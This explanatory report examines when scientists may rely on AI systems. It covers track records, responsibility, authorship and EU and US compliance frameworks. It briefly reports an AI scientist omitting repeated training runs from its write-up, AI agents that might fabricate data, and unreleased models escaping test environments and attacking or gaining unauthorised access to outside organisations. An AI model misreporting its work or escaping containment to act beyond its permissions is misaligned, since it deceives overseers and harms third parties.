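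Durán and Pozzi use the example of BenevolentAI, a drug-discovery system that draws on scientific literature and other data. It identified baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team behind the proposal agreed that doctors should be cautious about giving it to those patients. Durán and Pozzi think this debate strengthened the justification for the result without anyone having to look inside the system.

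It is easy to confuse evidence about an AI system with evidence about one of its answers. When doctors rely on clinical trials of a drug that an AI system suggested, they are no longer deferring to the system. The trials support deferring to its next suggestion only if they are counted in its track record, along with trials of its unsuccessful suggestions.

Durán and Pozzi raise two objections of their own to computational reliabilism. The first is that a system can be reliable overall and still make a rare mistake with terrible consequences, such as telling a cancer patient that they are healthy. Computational reliabilism would still count the system as reliable, but it is unclear whether doctors should keep using it as before. The second, which they call "the tyranny of the few", is that researchers rarely have all the relevant indicators, so the few they do have can influence their judgement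 too much.

Durán and Pozzi's standard for reliability is also low. They define a reliable algorithm as one that consistently gives outputs of scientific value "more often than not". A system that is right 55% of the time might meet that definition, but its answer to a yes-or-no question would be weak evidence, and a scientist with a better record should usually prefer her own view.

### Which cases does the record cover?

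A figure such as 95% describes a system's performance on one collection of cases. The heart-failure laboratory's next question belongs to many collections, such as questions about proteins, questions about heart disease, and questions with no published answer. The system may have a different record on each, so "drug discovery" is far too broad a domain to use when deciding whether to defer.

The proportion of true and false cases matters too. Suppose developers tested a system on a set of proteins, half of which caused the disease. It correctly classified 95% of the causes and 95% of the other proteins. In a real blood sample, perhaps only one protein in 100 is a cause. The odds that a protein the system nominates is a cause are then 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%. This is the same as in the example with the 99% test, but here no scientist has disagreed and the system is working exactly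 as well as it did in testing. The laboratory would be wrong to read the record as a 95% chance that each nominated protein is a cause.

A short record can also be due to luck. Nineteen correct answers out of 20 is a 95% success rate, but a system whose true accuracy is 80% will do at least that well about 7% of the time. A developer who tests ten such systems and publishes only the best result has about an even chance of showing a record at least this good.

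The value of a track record depends partly on who chose the test cases, who marked the answers and whether anyone recorded the failures. Outsiders cannot tell from a score whether a developer tested its own system honestly and carefully. The record is much stronger if an independent group chose new cases, fixed the marking rules in advance and published every attempt. The record must also cover the version in use, because changes to the model or its tools can introduce errors that the old tests did not measure.

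Lange concludes that few current systems easily meet the three requirements for deference: sustained accuracy in their domain, continuing checks on their reliability, and some way for users to notice when an exception applies. AI systems have become much more accurate since he wrote, but greater accuracy does not meet the other two requirements. He thinks some narrow medical-imaging systems come close, if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation and doctors have a way to question unusual results.

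### What the biologist may believe

Suppose an independent group had tested the current version of the heart-failure laboratory's system on hundreds of biobanks similar to the laboratory's own, with a realistic proportion of harmless proteins, and 90% of the proteins the system nominated had turned out to be causes. A biologist who knew this and had no relevant evidence of her own could reasonably be about 90% confident in the next nomination without repeating the analysis.

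She should reconsider if the patients came from a group the tests left out, or if an equally reliable method gave a different answer. A colleague with an unpublished experiment in which blocking the protein did nothing could reasonably be much less confident from the start.

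## Can scientists depend on systems that cannot be held responsible?

Even if the biologist in the heart-failure laboratory has good evidence that the AI system is usually right, nobody may be able to fully explain why it left a group of patients out of its analysis. If a statistician had left them out, her colleagues could ask for her reasons and blame her if she had been careless. Koskinen argues that philosophers cannot yet explain how science works without a person who can answer for the work, because their accounts of trust in science rely on there always being one.

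Her argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Scientists cannot check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust one another, and it makes sense to trust only agents who can take responsibility for what they do.
2. A scientist may depend on an instrument she doesn't understand only if someone trustworthy does understand it and answers for it.
3. Scientists now depend on AI systems that are not responsible agents and that nobody fully understands, including their developers.
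4. So current accounts of trust in science do not cover science that depends on these systems.

The trust in the first premise concerns judgement as well as honesty. Someone who classifies heart scans, for example, has to decide whether borderline cases count as diseased. Including them catches more real disease but causes more false alarms, and the facts alone do not settle whether a missed case is worse than a false alarm. Colleagues who use her classifications trust her to have made an acceptable choice. They can ask for her records, and reviewers can question her, but these checks also depend on people being honest.

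The second premise explains why ordinary instruments fit the theory. Most biologists could not build a DNA sequencer, but they can trust engineers who understand how it works. With many AI systems, no engineer has that understanding. Koskinen's example is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers report a toaster whatever else is in the picture. Developers now know about the patch and can guard against it, but why it works is not entirely clear.

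The argument applies only when AI supplies the justification for a claim. If the laboratory treats the nominated protein as a suggestion and tests it, the experiment provides the evidence, and Koskinen agrees that the system's opacity does no harm. But an AI scientist that runs a whole project also analyses the data and decides what they show.

### Three ways out that Koskinen rejects

One answer is to require only reliability, as computational reliabilism does. Koskinen accepts that this describes how many scientists work, but objects that it treats trust and reliance as the same thing and leaves out the question of who is responsible.

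Another response is that the AI system does part of the work while people keep all the responsibility. The philosopher Ronald Giere described the Hubble Space Telescope as part of a large system of instruments, computers and people. In his view, the whole system produces knowledge, but only the people deserve praise or blame. This works for Hubble because it is somebody's job to understand each piece of equipment. Nobody can do that job for an essentially opaque AI system, so scientists depend on it as they would on a colleague, without being able to hold it responsible. Koskinen calls such a system a "quasi-agent", but the term does not solve the problem.

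The last solution is to treat the scientist and the AI system as a single extended agent, with the scientist responsible for both. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard allow this if the scientist can notice and respond when something goes wrong. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull as a toaster, but she could easily miss a subtler mistake. Andy Clark doesn't require such monitoring, since people rely on their own memories without monitoring how memory works.

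Koskinen replies that science is stricter than everyday life. Historians don't accept recollections as evidence without question, because they know how memory fails. Similarly, a scientist has to justify her claim with reasons that others can examine, and these need not resemble the thoughts that led her to it. An opaque AI system's output may have no such independent justification.

### Does anyone have to understand the system?

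Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, accepts that scientists must trust one another, but denies that someone must understand an instrument to be held responsible for it. In his view, it is enough that people can design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

He notes that parents are commonly liable for the damage their three-year-old causes, although they do not fully understand the child's behavior and the child's brain is more complex than any AI system. Researchers do not fully understand their own minds either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not take responsibility for their own conclusions, which is absurd.

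The example of the child is the weaker one because parents who pay for a broken vase don't vouch for anything the child says, whereas a scientist who publishes an AI system's analysis vouches for its conclusions. Koskinen drew a similar distinction in her reply to Peters. Developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for an opaque tool without being able to take what she calls "informed epistemic responsibility" for its results.

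The example of the researcher is much stronger, and Koskinen concedes in her reply that nobody needs to explain fully what happens in a scientist's head. She does require that someone be able to describe, on request, the basis of a classification and the criteria for individual cases. Peters (2024) answers in *Living with Uncertainty* that AI can meet this standard too. A neuroradiologist might support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on a brain scan and citing her training and her record of accuracy. Explanation tools can highlight the features that mattered most to an AI classifier, and developers can supply the rest.

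Such explanations may be wrong, but developers can test them. If a tool indicates that a classifier relied on one region of a scan, they can mask that region and see whether performance drops. They can also compare the results of several tools. Peters argues that, besides making a system accurate, developers should have experts validate it, involve scientists in its design, keep monitoring it and provide explanations faithful enough for the purpose. Some uncertainty will remain, so he suggests that trust should come in degrees.

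Peters is right that full understanding is too much to ask. But the neuroradiologist's explanation works partly because other doctors can see the plaques and already know they are linked to the disease. If a classifier relied on a faint texture with no known connection to Alzheimer's, highlighting the texture would show doctors what influenced the answer, but not why it should count as evidence. They would have to rely on the classifier's past accuracy.

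An AI scientist is in some ways easier to question than an image classifier, because it writes code that others can rerun and gives reasons in ordinary language. But its choices about what to leave out are harder to check. In Epoch's test, for example, only someone who read the logs could discover the repeated training runs that GPT-5.6 Sol had left out of its write-up.

Peters's weaker notion of responsibility also becomes harder to apply when an AI scientist runs a whole project. The laboratory can follow the project, but usually only the developer can retrain the model, and developers don't usually follow each laboratory's project. Neither has all the control that Peters describes, so they would need to agree on who monitors what. He admits that the checks on AI developers may not yet be as strong as those on scientists, and says that the two groups still have to set up shared rules for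 testing and auditing. So his reply shows how people could be held responsible for an AI scientist, but not that they already are.

### Trusting the people who did the tests

Ortmann also denies that someone has to understand the instrument, but wants scientists to trust its evaluators. *Of opaque oracles* presents the protein-structure system AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. Scientists can rely on it without anyone understanding everything it learned in training, provided that trustworthy researchers have tested it and firmly established its reliability for the use in question. This partly answers Koskinen's complaint that reliabilists leave out responsibility, because the evaluators are people who can be held responsible for their work.

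The reply works well for AlphaFold2, which has one well-defined task. Even there, scientists can infer more from a good test record than it supports. Zakharova (2024) points out in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* that researchers mostly do not test the individual predictions before using them in further modelling, for instance in drug discovery, and that experiments come much later. Duede agrees that scientists can be justified in believing that such models are reliable, but argues that the grounds for that belief are new to philosophy.

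An AI scientist does not have one well-defined task. It may choose a different method for every project, and some projects will be unlike anything in its tests. Evaluators can vouch for how often it succeeded on the projects they examined, but they can't explain why it dropped a hypothesis in a project they have never seen. Ortmann's reply therefore covers routine work that closely resembles the tests. For more original work, somebody has to examine the project itself.

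Hoda Heidari and Aydin Mohseni have a different objection. They accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge, but hold that science also aims at understanding. When a biologist depends on a statistician, someone in the scientific community still has the understanding she lacks, and others can question it. When no human understands an AI system's result, that understanding is missing from the whole community. This is a good reason to keep studying the result, but it doesn't show that using it in the meantime is irrational. Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors use a treatment that works in clinical trials before anyone knows why it works.

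### Research tool or research partner?

Some of this disagreement is about what kind of thing an AI system is. Bruynseels and colleagues ask the question about foundation models, which developers train on large datasets and can use for many tasks. They find the comparison with a thermometer too simple, because a foundation model results from many decisions about which data and methods to rely on, and its training data come from scientists who also had to trust one another and their instruments.

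But calling the model a partner suggests that it shares the team's values or can make commitments to the team. Bruynseels and colleagues point out that language models have no intentions and produce output without regard to whether it is true. They distinguish relying on a model from trusting the people and organisations behind it, and they apply this distinction even to AI agents.

Outsiders need some access to a model before they can judge whether those organisations deserve trust. Google DeepMind introduced AlphaFold3 without releasing the code, and academics objected that they could not fully examine the system. Some began work on more open alternatives, and DeepMind released the code six months later. Publishing code lets other people test a neural network, even if it does not make the network easy to understand.

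### Why journals do not accept AI authors

If an AI system is a tool, the people who use it must answer for the work. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, apply this to systems that can do research with little supervision. They argue that an author must be able to take moral responsibility for a paper and consent to its publication. This requires understanding one's duties and having one's own motive to fulfil them, and they see too little evidence that current AI systems have either. They also reject the word "scientist" for these systems, because scientists belong to a community whose members agree to live by shared values.

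Most journals and publishers have barred AI systems from being listed as authors since several papers named ChatGPT as a co-author soon after its release in 2022. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, also holds that AI systems cannot be authors, on the grounds that they cannot take responsibility for a paper.

Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, agrees that AI systems cannot answer for papers, but denies that scientific authors have to. Hardwig's example of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom could not have explained their colleagues' numbers, supports him. Levy sees three options for journals: drop responsibility as a criterion for authorship, keep it and substantially change how human authorship works, or ask each author to answer only for their own contribution.

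The last option fits large collaborations best. Together, the 99 physicists could presumably answer for the whole paper. But if an AI system did the analysis, nobody answers for it unless a person takes responsibility for it. Listing the AI system as an author would not give readers anyone to question, though Levy may be right that existing practice is inconsistent.

The problem is harder when the AI system does nearly everything. Resnik and colleagues imagine a scientist who assigns a project to an agent, receives a finished draft two weeks later, makes some revisions and has the agent submit it. She may not have contributed enough to count as an author, and the agent can't be one, so the paper may have no eligible author. They argue that people should take a substantial part in the research from the start. If it is too late for that, someone could still audit the data, reproduce an experiment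 or propose another interpretation.

In *AI and Responsible Authorship*, Pennock treats being an author as less about writing the text than about authorising the paper as a fair account of the evidence. On this view, a person who audits the data is doing what an author needs to do, even if the audit might look like work invented to get her name on the paper.

### Three duties for the people who use AI

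Resnik and colleagues give authors who use AI research agents three duties.

Authors should stay involved throughout the project and supervise the agent as they would a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who will make mistakes and need criticism. The comparison applies only to supervision and does not make the agent a colleague. Critics may object that so much supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous system, but Resnik and colleagues think that scientists should not sacrifice rigour and accountability for efficiency.

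Authors should disclose what the agent did, for example whether it designed or carried out the experiments, and give its name, version and training data. The methods section is a suitable place for this.

After publication, authors should answer questions, share data and code, and correct or retract the paper if necessary. If an AI agent fabricated data, the human author should bear the moral responsibility and may also face legal consequences.

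The last duty is stricter than the standard for senior scientists, who do not normally take full responsibility for a student's misconduct. But a student, unlike an AI agent, can be held responsible for her actions. US federal rules on research misconduct cover reckless behaviour as well as deliberate fraud, and Resnik and colleagues argue that using AI to conduct research without reviewing its output is reckless. They acknowledge that such a charge would be unprecedented and that institutions need guidance on how to distinguish negligence from recklessness.

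There is growing agreement that authors should disclose AI use, but not on which uses, in how much detail or where in the paper. Resnik and colleagues would limit disclosure to substantial and deliberate uses, such as analysing data or writing text. *Disclosing generative AI use for writing assistance should be voluntary* (Hosseini et al., 2025) argues that authors should decide whether to disclose help with writing. Readers learn much more about the evidence from a disclosure that AI chose which patients to exclude than from one that it corrected the author's grammar.

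Disclosure is also hard to enforce, because editors usually cannot see how a paper was produced. Heidari and Mohseni suggest an approach that is easier to test, in which authors state whether any human can explain why an AI-found result holds, and a named person answers for each research question and conclusion. Reviewers can catch a false claim to understand a result by asking about it, but they are unlikely to catch a false account of who wrote the first draft.

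### Can one person answer for 300 papers?

In one test of AI in physics, a paper typically cost about $25, so 300 papers would cost about $7,500. If a scientist needed 20 hours to review the plan, data, code, logs and text of each one, reviewing all 300 would take her 6,000 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. If she spent an hour on each, she would finish in about two months but have little time to check anything beyond the text, and made-up datasets may be detectable only from the logs and code.

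Disclosure is the easiest of the three duties to carry out at this scale, because software can record which system did what. Accountability is easy only if it means accepting blame. A scientist can sign 300 papers in an afternoon and promise to retract any that turn out to be wrong, but she can't explain an analysis she has never studied.

She could check a random sample instead. If 30 of the 300 papers had serious flaws, a sample of 20 would miss all of them about 11% of the time. Even a clean sample would be evidence only about how reliable the system is, and she still couldn't answer questions about the other 280 papers. The same is true if she has a second AI system review everything, however useful its comments are.

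These figures are only an illustration, but researchers already have trouble checking AI output on a much smaller scale. *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) describes researchers who thought aloud while using AI tools in the early stages of their work. They could not tell where the output came from, so they checked it by hand or judged it by signs of credibility, and used the tools only for lower-stakes tasks. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) points out that agents now make thousands of decisions without human involvement. At this scale, it is hard to see what happened, decide who is responsible and reproduce the result.

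More people could share the work, though someone would still have to pay for the 6,000 hours. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research—but Raise Ethical Red Flags* describes a proposal for institutions to create roles such as AI-validation specialists. If these specialists did most of the checking, they would be best able to answer questions about it, so papers should name them and describe what they checked.

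The alternative is to publish fewer papers. STOC's limit of five submissions per author is a crude version of this, since the number of papers a person could defend varies from none to more than five. A scientist with 300 AI-written papers could study a few closely enough to publish them under her own name. She could release the rest labeled as unreviewed machine output and let others decide whether they are worth checking.

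## What do trustworthy AI frameworks require, and how is compliance shown?

Peters's answer to Koskinen depends on developers and scientists agreeing on rules for testing and auditing AI systems. Governments and standards bodies have already written general frameworks for trustworthy AI, and the compliance argument rests on the assumption that a system which satisfies them deserves trust. Under most of them, developers assess their own systems, and none sets a minimum accuracy for scientific work.

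### Principles without an examiner

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) came from advisers whom the European Commission had appointed. They call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: people can supervise the system and overrule it.
- Technical robustness and safety, which includes accuracy and repeatable results.
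- Privacy and data governance.
- Transparency: people can trace how the system reached a result, and know that they are dealing with AI.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.
- Societal and environmental well-being.
- Accountability: outsiders can audit the system, and people it harms can seek redress.

In July 2020, after a trial with more than 350 stakeholders, the High-Level Expert Group on AI turned these requirements into a questionnaire, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). Developers and users fill it in themselves, and nobody checks their answers or decides whether they pass. A developer can truthfully answer that it monitors accuracy even if the system's accuracy is low. The guidelines are not binding, though the EU drew on them when it wrote the AI Act.

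The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. Governments that sign up make a political commitment, with no legal force, to promote AI that benefits people and the planet, respects human rights and democratic values, is transparent, is robust and secure, and has someone accountable for it. The OECD tracks how countries apply the principles but does not assess individual systems, so a company that calls its product "OECD-compliant" is giving its own opinion.

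The main framework in the United States is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) from NIST, the government's standards institute. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; protective of privacy; and fair, with harmful bias managed.

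NIST treats validity and reliability as necessary for trustworthiness. A system is valid if objective evidence shows that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. It is reliable if it performs as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Accuracy, or how close results are to the true values, is a separate property that contributes to validity.

For the heart-failure laboratory, this is probably the most useful idea in any of the frameworks, because it ties trustworthiness to a specific use. A developer that tested its system only on looking up established drug targets would have no basis for calling it valid for finding new ones.

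But NIST doesn't specify how accurate a system has to be. As arc42's *NIST AI RMF* points out, the framework is a process for managing risk, with no fixed set of controls. An organisation assigns responsibilities, works out where a system will operate and what could go wrong, measures the risks and then deals with them. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in its database of AI policies, describes the framework as voluntary. NIST does not certify organisations that use it.

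Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still current, but NIST is revising it. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. Removing them would not necessarily change the framework's guidance on validity, but it could change its guidance on fairness. An organisation that claims to follow the framework should therefore name the version.

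### A certificate for the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. An organisation that adopts it writes an AI policy, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and effects on people, keeps records, audits itself and corrects problems.

Unlike the guidelines and principles, this standard comes with an outside check. The organisation can hire a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and look for evidence that people follow the procedures. The organisation has to correct any serious faults they find before it gets a certificate. The auditors return at intervals, and the organisation can lose the certificate if its practice gets worse.

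The auditors examine the organisation, so the certificate does not show that any particular product works. Two certified companies could sell systems for finding drug targets, one right 95% of the time and the other 60%. A certificate is still useful, because a company that records faults and assigns someone to correct them is more likely to notice if its system gets worse. The organisation chooses which of its activities to have audited, so a buyer should also check what the certificate covers.

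### The AI Act's high-risk rules

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these frameworks that is itself a law. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. It bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. (A provider is, roughly, whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under their own name.) A system can become high-risk in either of two ways:

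- Its intended use is on the list in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement.
- It is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices, and that law requires an outside assessment.

The EU AI Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights, so bad science matters under the Act only when it leads to such harm. Software that ranks applicants for a university job is normally high-risk, but an AI scientist that proposes drug targets for the same university normally isn't, even if its mistakes waste years of work. It can be hard to tell which systems are high-risk. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's briefing, describes the Commission's draft guidelines on classifying them.

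Articles 9 to 15 of the Act contain the main requirements. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logging, give users clear instructions and make human oversight possible. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider has to state the accuracy in the instructions, but the Act sets no minimum, because a level acceptable for one use may be dangerous for another.

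These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and a year later for the products in Annex I. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. The legislators said this was mainly because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities and assessment procedures.

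Separate rules already apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind Claude and GPT. Providers must document their models, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

### How a provider shows conformity

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. For almost every use in Annex III, the provider does this alone. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, also used on toys and electrical goods sold in Europe.

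Among the systems listed in Annex III, outside assessors, called notified bodies, have a role only for biometric systems such as facial recognition. So the CE mark on software that ranks job applicants will usually mean that the provider has declared its own product compliant.

The procedure for medical devices and other Annex I products is stricter. The provider follows the assessment procedure in the product law, which also covers the AI Act's requirements. If that procedure involves a notified body, it comes closer than any other in these frameworks to an independent examination of the system itself. The assessors examine the technical documentation and the quality management system. They can also ask for the training and test data, demand more tests, and run tests themselves if the provider's are not good enough.

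Some product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they follow recognised standards. The European Union's Omnibus kept that option for manufacturers of products containing high-risk AI, but only if they apply standards, or equivalent specifications from the Commission, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

These are "harmonised standards", which the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write at the European Commission's request to turn legal requirements into detailed technical instructions. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews each finished standard and, if it reflects the law accurately, submits it for reference in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume it meets the corresponding requirement, though they can still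 act on evidence that it doesn't. Providers may ignore the standard, but must then show compliance another way.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announces the first standard written to support the Act. The standard covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires, which includes written procedures for design, testing, data management and reporting serious incidents. Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology regulation, reports that EN 18286 became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026.

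A company that follows EN 18286 can be presumed to meet the EU AI Act's requirements for quality management, but not its requirements for accuracy, which fall under Article 15. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives neither presumption, because that standard is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

CEN and CENELEC have also allowed drafts to skip the final formal vote so that the standards come out sooner. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can do so if the consultation on it has a positive result, and that the drafting committee will then address comments from the consultation in the standard's next version. CEN and CENELEC call this exceptional and temporary, but a standard could give companies a legal presumption while known criticisms of it remain unanswered.

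The table compares the frameworks, including the Commission's guidelines for researchers who use generative AI.

| Framework | Status in December 2026 | Who assesses | What they examine | What a pass establishes | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group's guidelines | Voluntary | The developer or user | The system and the practices around it, through a questionnaire | The organisation believes it meets the seven requirements | Nothing automatic |
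| OECD principles | Political commitment by governments | Nobody, for individual systems | Countries' policies | There is no pass | Nothing for the developer |
| NIST framework | Voluntary, under revision | The organisation or someone it hires | A system's risks and how the organisation manages them | The organisation reports having followed the process | Nothing, unless a contract or another law adds a penalty |
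| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | A certification body | The organisation's procedures and records | The organisation manages AI as the standard requires | It must correct the faults, or it gets no certificate or loses the one it has |
| AI Act: most Annex III uses | Law, with duties from 2 December 2027 | The provider | Its own quality management system and technical documents | The provider takes legal responsibility for declaring that the system complies | The provider may not sell the system, and authorities can order its withdrawal or impose fines |
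| AI Act: Annex I products, such as many medical tests | Law, with duties from 2 August 2028 | Usually a notified body | The organisation, the documents and, if necessary, the system | The product meets the requirements for its intended use | No certificate and no sale, with withdrawal or fines if faults appear later |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Law, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | The provider, with the AI Office able to investigate | Documents, risk assessments and the model | There is no certificate | Fines of up to 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher |
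| Commission's guidelines on generative AI in research | Voluntary | Researchers, institutions and funders | How people use AI | There is no pass | Whatever the institution or funder decides |

### What the research exclusions leave out

The AI Act has two exclusions for research. Article 2(6) concerns AI used to do research, and Article 2(8) concerns research on AI itself. The Omnibus left both unchanged.

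Article 2(6), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, excludes AI systems and models from the Act, along with their output, if science is the "sole purpose" for which someone built them and brought them into use. If the heart-failure laboratory writes a program to analyse its protein data and uses it for nothing else, the Act doesn't apply to the program or the list of proteins it produces.

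If the laboratory instead uses a general-purpose agent that is also sold to banks and law firms, Article 2(6) does not exempt it, because the agent was not developed specifically for science. Recital 25, part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles, states that any other AI system that may be used for research "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation" (AI Act Explorer).

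A laboratory has few duties under the Act when it uses a system that is covered but not high-risk. For example, it must take measures to support its staff's knowledge of AI, but it has been clear in the Act since the Omnibus that the laboratory need not guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

The Act does not define scientific research, so it is unclear how much of a drug company's commercial work counts. The "sole purpose" condition is also hard to apply if a university develops a tool for research and a hospital later uses it to treat patients. Research is then no longer the only purpose, and the university's original intention would probably not protect the hospital.

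The exclusion in Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development of AI systems before they are placed on the market or put into service. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. For example, a team developing a diagnostic program on stored blood samples is covered, but a team trying the program out on current patients to guide their treatment is not.

Article 60 allows teams to test a high-risk system in the real world, with safeguards that include a plan approved by the authorities and, normally, the participants' informed consent. It used to cover only the uses in Annex III. The European Union's Omnibus extended it to Annex I products such as medical devices, without replacing the existing rules on testing those products.

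Neither exclusion removes other legal duties. A laboratory with patients' health records must still obey data protection law, and under Recital 25, research should follow recognised ethical and professional standards. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exceptions often do not fit how researchers work on AI. An exemption is also not evidence of quality, since an exempt system has not passed any assessment under the Act.

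### Do the exclusions cover AI companies' own tests?

This became a practical question in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their closed test environment without human direction and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

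Article 2(8) seems to favour the companies, since both incidents happened during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports lawyers as saying that the exclusion puts such testing beyond the Act's reach. There are at least three arguments against this view.

One argument for applying the Act is that the models affected real systems, and the exemption in Article 2(8) doesn't cover real-world testing. But the companies had meant to keep the tests contained, and it is unclear whether an accidental escape makes a laboratory test a real-world one. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex (2026) that the Act cannot create "a regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. That is a good reason to want the Act to apply, but it doesn't settle whether the text makes it apply.

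Another argument is that a company may already have put a model into service before releasing it, because the Act's definition includes using a system oneself for its intended purpose. Apollo Research, which studies risks from advanced AI, argues that Article 2(6) is a narrow exception and doesn't exempt all internal use of AI by companies. The Commission told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

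The third argument is about duties the companies already had. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models on the market must assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This seems the most promising route for the Commission because the Commission doesn't have to treat an escape as a product launch. The argument is weaker for a model the company never puts on the market.

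No authority or court has settled the matter. The AI Office found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, and Constantin reports that the office then sent formal requests for information. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex that the office's powers ultimately amount to fines. The Act also lets the Commission request that a provider restrict or withdraw a model, but the main penalty for refusing is a fine.

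The answer matters for science as well as security, because some recent discoveries came from unreleased models. For example, an internal Claude model found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm. If Anthropic was still testing that model, Article 2(8) probably applied. If its researchers were using the model routinely in their work, Anthropic may already have put it into service. It also could not easily rely on Article 2(6) unless it had developed the model only for scientific research.

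### Guidelines for the people who use generative AI

The European Commission also has guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research, which it wrote with European countries and research organisations. It published them in 2024 and calls them "living" guidelines because it means to keep revising them. They set no requirements for AI systems. Instead, they give advice to three groups:

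- Researchers should remain responsible for their results, disclose substantial uses of AI, protect confidential and personal data, and avoid using AI substantially in sensitive work such as peer review.
- Research institutions should train their staff, keep track of how they use AI, and where possible provide tools that the institution controls.
- Funders should support responsible use, ask applicants to be open about their use of AI, and be open about their own.

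The guidelines build on the European code of conduct for research integrity and the expert group's seven requirements. They are not legally binding, though a university or funder could write them into its own rules, much as journals have done with policies on AI authorship.

These guidelines fit the heart-failure laboratory's work better than most of the AI Act does. A researcher who follows them should check whether the evidence supports the nominated protein and tell readers what the AI did. But nobody inspects her analysis unless her institution, a funder or a journal chooses to.

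### From a drug target to a patient

As long as the laboratory uses its own purpose-built system only for research, Article 2(6) exempts the system and its nominations from the AI Act. If the laboratory uses a commercial agent, the underlying model's provider has duties under the rules for general-purpose models. The laboratory's use is still not high-risk, because Annex III does not list choosing a drug target. In either case, the laboratory can follow the Commission's research guidelines, use the NIST framework or buy from a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but none of these requires anyone to check whether the protein causes the disease.

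Suppose a company then develops a drug that blocks the protein. The AI Act's high-risk rules generally don't apply, even once patients start taking the drug, because Annex I does not include medicines and using AI to help choose a drug's target does not make the drug an AI system. The company needs permission to run clinical trials, and then has to convince a medicines regulator that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The regulator can judge this from the trials, even if nobody can explain why the AI picked the protein.

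The European Medicines Agency took a similar view in a 2024 paper on AI. It regarded drug discovery as mostly low-risk for regulators, because a poor choice mainly harms the company. The agency expects stricter standards if the AI's results form part of the evidence for approving a drug. An AI analysis used to show that a drug works would therefore be held to much stricter standards than one that suggested a target.

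The AI Act matters much more if the company also turns the system into a blood test that identifies which patients should receive the drug. A test that is essential for using a medicine safely and effectively needs an outside assessment under the EU's law on diagnostics. Since that law is listed in Annex I of the AI Act, the AI system becomes high-risk. A notified body would have to examine the evidence that the test works for its stated purpose, and a good record at nominating drug targets would not be enough.

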